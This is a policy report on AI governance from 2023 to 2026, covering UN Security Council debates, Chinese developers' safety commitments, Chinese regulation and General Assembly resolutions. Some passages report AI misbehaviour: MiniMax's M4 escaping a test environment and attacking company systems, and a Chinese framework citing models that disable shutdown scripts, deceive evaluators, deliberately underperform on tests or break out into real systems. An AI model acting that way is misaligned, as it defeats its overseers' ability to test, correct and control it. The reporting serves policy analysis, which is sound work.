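Blinken proposed a larger role for the Council than the United States had in 2023 or would in 2025. He said members should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", and compared the task to the Council's work on terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. He did not say which norms he meant or how the Council would enforce them. Most of the progress he described came from American initiatives, such as voluntary commitments by American companies, a network of AI safety institutes, and the declaration on military AI. He also mentioned a General Assembly resolution that China had introduced, and the agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping that only humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

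China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also welcomed that agreement but spent part of his speech attacking technology restrictions. In the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he says AI is "not a cake for a small group of people". He opposed "small circles targeting certain countries" and "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". He also criticised building high walls around small areas of technology, a reference to "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for tight controls on a limited set of sensitive technologies. The United States had expanded its chip controls earlier that month.

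Fu argued that such restrictions violated the right of all countries, especially developing ones, to use new technology on an equal footing. This turned a dispute between two large powers into a question of fairness to poorer countries, which have far more votes at the UN than rich ones. The argument has some force, since a country without advanced chips will struggle to build advanced AI, but the controls Fu had most reason to oppose were aimed mainly at China.

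Russia again said that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, argued that a global issue should not be limited to 15 countries, and he accused the United States of writing rules for others and then exempting itself. As an example, he cited Washington's blacklisting a week earlier of four more Russian technology companies, including one that makes facial recognition software.

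Several elected members wanted the Council to do more. Slovenia said the risks were already real, citing reports that AI was helping to identify targets in Gaza. It asked the Council to consider AI in its work on particular conflicts. South Korea warned that threats could come from AI "being out of human control" as well as from people abusing it. Algeria called for a binding framework on military AI. The meeting again ended without the Council adopting a text.

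### September 2025: Bengio, Choi and the American refusal

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the third meeting while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The first session, on 24 September, lasted three hours. So many countries wanted to speak that the Council resumed the debate twice, bringing the total to about seven hours.

Yoshua Bengio spoke as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts write for a group of governments and international organisations. He told the Council that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. He described three risks: a few companies or countries could gain too much power, criminals and terrorists could misuse AI, and humans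 could irreversibly lose control of advanced systems. He said governments should plan for loss of control even if they think it unlikely.

Of the six outside speakers at the three meetings, Bengio probably had the most useful advice for rival governments. States that distrust each other will not rely on promises about AI, so they need ways to check compliance, as they do with nuclear weapons. Researchers were working on software and hardware methods for doing this. Bengio asked for more investment in this work and supported a call by about 200 prominent people for international "red lines" that AI must not cross.

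The second speaker, Yejin Choi of Stanford, said that developers had put most of their effort and money into making models larger, which left research on the most advanced AI to a few companies in a few countries. She urged governments to fund smaller systems that learn from less data and to build shared datasets and computing facilities. She also wanted models that work properly in languages other than English.

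#### Two superpowers, opposite answers

Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said on behalf of the new Trump administration that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The UN press office's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, also quotes this line. Kratsios argued that heavy regulation stifles innovation and makes tyranny more likely because it concentrates power. Bengio had just warned the Council about loss of control, and Kratsios called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation and an obstacle to progress.

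As an alternative, he offered a new export programme under which American companies would sell other countries complete packages of AI technology, so those countries could build their own AI systems. He hoped this would make American AI the world's "gold standard".

Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, told the Council that its role in global AI governance was "indispensable". He said that AI must remain under human control and that countries should prevent the emergence of lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. He also promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy, and supported a central role for the UN, in line with the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced in 2023. Much of this was more appealing than Kratsios's speech, at least to governments that want a say in AI but have no large AI companies.

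But Ma asked little of the Council. He supported exploring the use of AI in peacekeeping and wanted members to pay attention to its misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. Neither proposal would restrict what China or any other state does with AI.

Russia kept to its position and also argued that Western states were overrepresented on the Council and might use it to preserve their technological lead. It wanted to leave AI-enabled cyberattacks to the new Global Mechanism on cybersecurity, and to leave weapons to the expert group in Geneva. Russia can block a text in both bodies, as it can in the Council. But its representative also said that a race to develop AI without matching efforts on safety could threaten humanity's future, which put Russia closer than the United States to Bengio on this point.

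The elected members made more specific suggestions than in earlier years. According to the United Nations transcript, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace and security. She was also open to having the Council recognise that international law must guide decisions on AI. Guyana said parties to conflicts were using AI to evade the Council's sanctions, and it proposed using AI to detect this. Panama wanted independent audits of AI systems and said private developers could not continue to escape public scrutiny.

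Pakistan's defence minister said that during that year's fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) against another. He was concerned that AI leaves leaders less time to decide and so less time for diplomacy. Pakistan was a party to the conflict, so its account of the weapons needs independent confirmation, but the minister's concern about time doesn't depend on that account.

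### How the Chinese and American positions changed

The United States changed its position much more than China. In nine months it went from wanting the Council to help enforce norms to rejecting central control by any international body. The obvious cause is the change of president in January 2025. The two positions are not strict opposites, because Blinken never offered to put American companies under UN authority, and a government can support shared norms while opposing a central regulator. But Kratsios did not suggest any role for the Council.

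Some of the American message stayed the same. All three speakers criticised governments that use AI for political control and presented American leadership as good for everyone. They also spoke about American AI companies as a group. DeLaurentis described a White House meeting with them about their responsibilities, Blinken listed their safety commitments, and Kratsios praised their products.

China's three speeches were much more alike. Each called for human control of AI, a leading role for the UN, more help for developing countries, and an end to technology restrictions. None named a Chinese AI developer. By September 2025 DeepSeek was famous and several Chinese companies were giving away strong models. Ma could have cited them as evidence that China shares its technology, but he described government plans and training programmes instead.

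The main change in China's position was how much importance it gave the Council. In 2023 Zhang suggested that the Council could study how AI affects conflicts and take measures to expand the UN's tools for peace, and in 2024 Fu described the UN as a whole as the main channel for governing AI. Ma went further with the word "indispensable". This may reflect a real change of view, but it was also easy to say once the United States had left the position open.

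China's actions suggest less enthusiasm. It held the Council's presidency in November 2023 and February 2025 but did not call a formal meeting on AI in either month. It also did not propose a draft on the subject at any of the three meetings.

### Why no text came out of the meetings

None of the three meetings produced a resolution or a presidential statement. The first two ended after the last speech. According to the United Nations, South Korea's stated aim for the third was to let countries exchange views. The UN's press summary of that meeting mentions no vote or adopted text.

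Russia's objections probably explain much of this. It could have blocked any text, and it said at every meeting that general discussions of AI belonged elsewhere. But in October 2024 it accepted the Swiss presidential statement on science and technology in general, so a similarly broad text that mentioned AI might have been possible while Biden was in office. Nobody seems to have tried one at the AI meetings, so there is no way to be sure. After January 2025, a sponsor would also have had to persuade Washington.

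Members could also continue the discussion in informal meetings. China had organised an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in May 2021, and Zhang later said that it had brought AI to the Council's attention for the first time. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held their meeting on hate speech and disinformation on 19 December 2023, according to Security Council Report. Switzerland held another in May 2024 on how AI could help peacekeepers.

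The meeting that Greece, France and South Korea organised in April 2025 was more directly connected to the formal debates. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said that the September debate built on it. South Korea held the Council's presidency in September, so it could bring the subject into the formal debate. Informal meetings can help prepare for formal debates in this way, but a formal text still needs Russian and American consent.

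On 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's two-year term on the Council, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement. Such a statement needs no other member's agreement, but it is not a Council text. A resolution would have needed at least five more votes and no veto from Britain, China, Russia or the United States.

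## Chinese developers in AI safety summits and voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

No Chinese company spoke at the Security Council's first three meetings on AI, but Chinese developers did take part in international discussions of AI safety. Alibaba and Tencent attended the first AI safety summit in 2023, and three Chinese start-ups later signed the main set of company commitments from these summits. A larger group, including DeepSeek, signed similar commitments in China. These commitments are all voluntary, and until 2026 there was little sign that the Chinese signatories were keeping the most demanding ones.

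### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Alibaba and Tencent were the only Chinese companies on the attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The list also included China's government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were not on it.

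China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which states agreed that many of AI's risks are international and best addressed through cooperation. Chinese companies had a smaller role. On the second day of the summit, the United States, Britain and several of their partners agreed with a group of American and European developers that governments should help test new models before release. Neither China nor any Chinese company joined this agreement.

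At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean hosts asked companies to make their own promises. The hosts had approached Chinese companies beforehand, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. Of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, only Zhipu was Chinese.

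#### What Zhipu promised

Zhipu's main promise was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris. The full text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI laws and policies. Under it, a company promises to do the following:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
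2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them and give specific examples.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk down far enough, the company must not develop or release the model at all.

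Zhipu also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, report publicly on it, and explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in checking it. A company can withhold details that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information, but should share them with trusted parties such as its home government.

The fourth promise matters most for a company like Zhipu, which cannot recall its open-weight models. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and no outside body has the authority to rule that it has crossed one. A company could technically meet the commitments by setting thresholds so high that none of its models will reach them soon.

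#### Paris and New Delhi

MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Singer had hoped that Paris would produce a broader consensus between Chinese and Western developers. But DeepSeek, which had just become famous for R1, did not sign, nor did Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had turned down an invitation to the summit.

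China's government was more active in Paris. It signed the closing statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Leading Chinese institutions also used the summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a part in global discussions. China's leaders had expressed concern about safety, but their immediate priority was economic growth.

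The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused on the benefits of AI for development and paid less attention to severe risks. China and the United States both endorsed its declaration, but the summit did not lead more Chinese developers to join the Seoul commitments. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no additions after 7 February 2025.

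### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

By the time of the Paris summit, most large Chinese developers had signed a separate set of domestic commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised the commitments. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced them in December 2024.

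AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the 17 first signatories by legal name. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed through its cloud business. Others have little to do with frontier AI, such as Megvii, which is best known for facial recognition, and the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile. Of the four Chinese developers that attract the most attention abroad, Z.ai signed both sets of commitments, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese set, and Moonshot was not among the first signatories of either.

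#### How the two texts compare

Singer found the texts very similar, with some identical language, and concluded that the Chinese commitments were probably based directly on the Seoul ones. The table compares their main provisions.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams |
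| Risk assessment | Before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Throughout development and deployment |
| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", not explained further |
| If a model exceeds the limits | Do not develop or release it unless safeguards are enough | No equivalent |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming (simulated attacks) for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release or update, and tests of reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
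| Open-source models | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Data | No detailed clause | Protect training data from tampering, encrypt operational data and control access |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Test infrastructure for weaknesses and plan for incidents |
| Transparency | Report publicly on capabilities, limits and how the company applies its framework | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
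| Research | Give priority to research on societal risks | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots |
| Deadline | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | None |

Singer interpreted the similarities as a quiet consensus among leading developers in both countries. That consensus covers general good practice, such as testing models and describing their limits, but the Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul clause that would stop a release. Singer suggested that such a clause may have seemed too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

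The Chinese commitments do have some advantages. They cover open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not specifically address even though open-weight models are among China's main AI exports. They may also carry more weight than an ordinary industry pledge, because a ministry is behind them and voluntary commitments in China can develop into regulation. According to Singer, recommendations and a self-discipline pledge drawn up by the Alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

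#### What signatories have added since

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the new safety association reissued the commitments with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek did not take part in this second round. Its absence may mean little, because by some accounts the second text was a plan for further work that companies were not yet supposed to sign, and DeepSeek and others had disclosed that month how they were carrying out the original commitments.

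Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* records that, by spring 2026, 13 Chinese companies had also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, systems that use software and other tools to carry out tasks. The focus on agents made sense because an agent that misunderstands an instruction can delete files or send money, while a chatbot can only give a bad answer.

### Have they kept their promises?

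The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks which companies have done so. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had not. That October, AI Frontiers reported that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with such policies, none of them Chinese.

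Some developers outside China also defaulted. The French company Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and a research institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing by March 2025, while IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count as full frameworks. But all the leading American developers had published frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR doesn't endorse the policies it lists, so a listing shows that a company has written down its plans, not that they are adequate or that the company follows them.

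DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai usually publish technical reports or model cards with their main models, but these mostly cover design, training and benchmark scores. The leading American developers disclose less about how they build their models and more about their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in which outside experts grade companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D and Alibaba a D−, but xAI and Meta scored about as badly, so the main gap was between three American developers and everyone else. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which disadvantages those that report mainly to a regulator.

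#### Tests by Chinese organisations

Some of the best evidence on Chinese models comes from China. CAICT has tested models for safety and security and found high risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the results are anonymous. Anonymity probably encourages companies to take part, but it also prevents customers from knowing which models to avoid. CAICT also found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

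Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025, along with test results. Concordia AI, its partner on the framework, has run a public platform that monitors frontier models. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

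#### A change in late 2026

Chinese developers became more cautious during 2026. By September Z.ai was releasing its model GLM-5.3 in stages, which gives a company time to find problems before it publishes the weights. In October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. ByteDance set up a new safety department.

MiniMax went further with M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. In the company's tests, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks and found many serious flaws in widely used open-source code. It also escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked MiniMax's systems. The company then strengthened its defences. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, that MiniMax restricted some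 capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few research institutions in China.

MiniMax found a dangerous capability and limited the release because of it, which is close to what it agreed to when it joined the Seoul commitments. How well the restriction works will depend on how MiniMax removed the capability, since users may be able to restore it with further training.

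In early December 2026, DeepSeek published a systemic risk policy describing how it will assess and reduce threats from more powerful models, with stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced ones. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but the policy is roughly the kind of document that signatories had promised to publish by February 2025. It is too early to know whether the policy will lead DeepSeek to delay or cancel a release.

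Commercial interests may explain some of this caution, because business customers don't want agents that break into systems. Government pressure probably matters too. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as complying with rules.

### The rules at home

The strictest rules for Chinese developers govern the content their products generate for the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment deals largely with content, including political content that the government forbids. A company can therefore face strict supervision without having to show that its model can't help someone build a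 weapon.

Other binding rules address particular harms. In 2026 the Chinese government regulated AI companion services and banned AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. By contrast, the revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI but adds no legal requirements for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

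Courts are also starting to set standards. In autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion requiring people harmed by generative AI software to show that the provider was at fault. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains that, according to official commentary on the opinion, developers and providers have a greater duty of care when their systems are more autonomous. The standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a physical body.

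#### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Chinese officials have dealt with the most severe AI risks mainly through guidance. The most important example is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, China's national standards committee on cybersecurity, released on 14 September 2026. Companies and research institutes helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

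TC260 had published two earlier versions. The 2024 version covered flaws in AI itself and risks from its use. The 2025 version added wider effects on society. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in that version about misuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The 2026 version focuses on agents and has a separate appendix on managing their risks.

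Its description of loss of control is unusually concrete for an official document. The committee lists models that obtain system access without permission, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. In other reports, models that recognised a test deliberately did worse to get a more favourable result, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. The committee also sees early signs that AI is speeding up its own improvement, and wants people to watch whether this goes beyond their ability to predict and control it.

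The committee acknowledges that open models have weak safeguards, but it also criticises closed models because their rules are opaque and outsiders find them hard to audit.

Some of the framework continues China's arguments at the Security Council. The committee lists export controls that block the supply of chips and software among the security risks of AI, the same complaint Chinese ambassadors made in 2023 and 2024. It also calls innovation the "first priority" (in translation) and gives the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has proposed, a role in international cooperation.

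The framework is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called it a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies. Courts might also use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, though the Supreme People's Court's opinion doesn't necessarily require this. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and false answers among the concerns behind it, which are more ordinary problems than loss of control.

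### How freely Chinese companies can act abroad

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all signed commitments that two foreign governments had organised, so Chinese companies can make international promises, but it is less clear how much official approval they need. No general rule seems to require a company to get permission before it signs a voluntary pledge or speaks at a conference, but the government has many informal ways to discourage either. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might disclose confidential information.

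Companies also have good reason to stay close to official policy. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering" a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A Chinese developer that then publicly supported the proposal would have contradicted the government it depends on for permits and, in some cases, for computing power and investment.

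In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Concordia AI concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

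The proposed controls could hinder international safety testing. If a Chinese company gave a foreign institute an unreleased model to test, officials might treat the transfer as an export. The company could more easily publish the weights for anyone to test, but the tests would then come too late to stop the release.

### Track-two dialogues

Scientists have been freer than companies to discuss catastrophic risks across borders. They often do so in track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts, former officials or companies from rival states. The best-known series on this subject, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in October 2023 and has since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, who later spoke at the Security Council, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University.

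In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines for AI. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction. These are more specific than anything states have agreed to at the Security Council. But the participants signed as individuals, so the red lines did not bind any government or developer.

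Such talks can still influence policy through the people who attend. Yao is among the leaders of China's safety association, along with Zeng Yi, who spoke at the Security Council in 2023, and the governance scholar Xue Lan, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for international limits on AI, and its memo collects statements that suggest China would cooperate. But it would be hard to show that the talks changed China's official guidance, because the same concerns were spreading through published research.

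Cooperation becomes much harder when it requires access to models. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations. Recognition would be easier if each country's evaluators could repeat some of the other's tests. But at a meeting in Singapore that spring, a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to one of its models, and the company declined.

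Anthropic had clear reasons to refuse. It had barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services since September 2025, and the United States has accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. An evaluator with extensive access could also learn how to misuse the model. The Seoul commitments did not oblige Anthropic to agree, because they mention testing by home governments and independent evaluators but give foreign institutions no right to test models. Similarly, MiniMax will offer M4's restricted capabilities only to institutions in China. Chinese and American scientists may therefore be unable to check each other's most capable models for dangerous abilities, even if they agree on which abilities are dangerous.

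## General Assembly resolutions, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, 2023 to 2026

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on civilian AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel and a forum where governments discuss AI with companies and researchers. None of these texts imposes legal duties on AI developers. They matter more for their wording, because diplomats tend to reuse phrases that every government has already accepted, so a country that supplies such a phrase gains some influence over later texts.

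### China's initiative and the Secretary-General's advisers

China set out its position before either resolution. On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short statement of principles. China wants every country, whatever its size or political system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also wants AI to stay under human control, with testing that depends on the level of risk. The initiative's most concrete proposal is for the UN to discuss an international institution to govern AI, and for developing countries to have more say in how AI is governed.

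A good part of the initiative concerns access to technology. China objected to "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI, much as its ambassador had at the Security Council in July. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before Xi's speech. The timing was a coincidence, but the dispute over chips helps explain why the initiative gives equal access as much space as safety. China was still pursuing the theme in July 2026, when it sent the UN's new cybersecurity body a paper on respecting each country's "digital sovereignty", according to ChinaTechNews's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

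On 26 October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its 39 members, who served as individuals, included employees of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Both Chinese members were academics. Zeng Yi had spoken at the Security Council that summer, and Zhang Linghan was a legal scholar.

The advisers delivered their final report in September 2024. They recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. They also proposed a fund and a training network for developing countries. They did not recommend an international AI agency, though they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew.

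### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States submitted its draft resolution with 54 other states on 11 March 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) does not list China, India or Russia among the first sponsors. By the time the Assembly adopted the resolution ten days later, more than 120 other states had backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, and China was among them.

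The American resolution lists many measures for governments to encourage, including testing AI systems before release, letting users and outsiders report flaws and misuse, and labelling AI-generated material where technically feasible. In its strongest passage, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". It did not give examples of such systems or assign anyone to identify them.

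China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and said China's was about "capacity building", or helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and develop AI. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) fits that description. It encourages richer countries to offer training, joint laboratories and other assistance, and asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties that developing countries face.

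| | American-led resolution | Chinese-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Sponsors | The United States and more than 120 others | More than 140 states |
| Main subject | Safe AI that serves development | Building AI capacity in developing countries |
| Testing and reporting of flaws | A detailed list of measures | No comparable list |
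| Human rights | A separate passage, with a call to stop using incompatible systems | Shorter references |
| Sharing technology | On "mutually agreed terms" | On the same terms, in a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Open-source AI | A possible way to narrow digital divides | Both benefits and risks |
| Military AI | Left out | Left out |

The phrase "non-discriminatory business environment" is the closest the Chinese resolution comes to an objection to American export controls. It is vague enough for the United States to accept, because Washington can say that its controls protect national security and do not discriminate. Fu was blunter on the day the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. He thanked the United States for its positive role in the negotiations, then strongly criticised a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese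 AI.

Both resolutions also lack provisions that a security agreement would need, namely limits on what an AI system may be able to do and a way to check what a company or government has done. A state could therefore join the consensus while giving up almost nothing. Adoption without a vote means only that no government asked for one, and each remains free to interpret the text in its own way.

### How the wording spread

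"Safe, secure and trustworthy" was an American slogan before the UN adopted it. The Biden administration used it in July 2023 for the promises it had collected from AI companies, and in October in the title of an executive order. The March 2024 resolution defines the phrase for an AI system's whole life, from design to decommissioning. Under this definition, a system must be reliable, explainable and respectful of human rights, among other things.

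Three months later, China's resolution kept the phrase and most of the American definition, word for word. It left out privacy, responsibility and a focus on sustainable development, but kept human rights. China had therefore sponsored a resolution that contained an American standard for good AI, although no outside body can tell China whether its systems meet that standard.

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a wider UN declaration called the Pact for the Future. They applied the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to emerging technologies in general. They also decided to create the scientific panel and the dialogue that Guterres's advisers had recommended. In its resolution of August 2025, the Assembly made safe, secure and trustworthy AI one of the subjects of that dialogue, although Donald Trump had by then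 revoked the Biden executive order that the phrase came from.

The phrase "capacity-building" is much older than AI diplomacy, and the American resolution had already called for capacity-building in AI before China made it the main subject of a separate resolution. In the Compact, governments promised AI capacity-building partnerships and asked the Secretary-General to look for voluntary ways to fund them. Capacity-building then became part of another of the dialogue's four themes, which Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* describes as bridging AI divides through capacity-building and digital access.

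In July 2026 the UN helped launch a network of centres for AI capacity-building, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai is a founding member, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). China's 2024 resolution had encouraged states to set up such centres, but most of the money has yet to be provided. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on commitments that governments had already made.

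China may have built AI capacity abroad mainly by releasing open-source models, and less through its diplomatic commitments. An unnamed speaker suggested this at a discussion among policy experts in July 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). The suggestion seems plausible, because a university in a poor country can download an open-weight model today, while a UN training programme takes years to reach it. But DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't need a General Assembly resolution to publish their weights, and they can stop doing so at any time.

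China's resolution includes a disclaimer that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. This is the most literal case of copying, as the same words appear in the June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the panel and the dialogue. A July draft went further and limited the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain". Separate resolutions cover military AI and exclude civilian AI.

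This division is awkward for frontier AI. A single model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to a bank's security team, a criminal gang and an army, but diplomats in the Assembly discuss it in separate processes depending on who is using it.

### Who controls the panel

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the August 2025 resolution. The hardest question was how much influence governments should have over the scientists. Under a draft of 15 May 2025, a 20-member committee would have appointed the panel, and states would have nominated and elected half the committee through a new "Plenary on AI" (CADE, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). The June draft was less detailed and added a condition that the panel's report be "non-prescriptive" (CADE, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*).

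Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution without guidance on how the panel should make its own rules.

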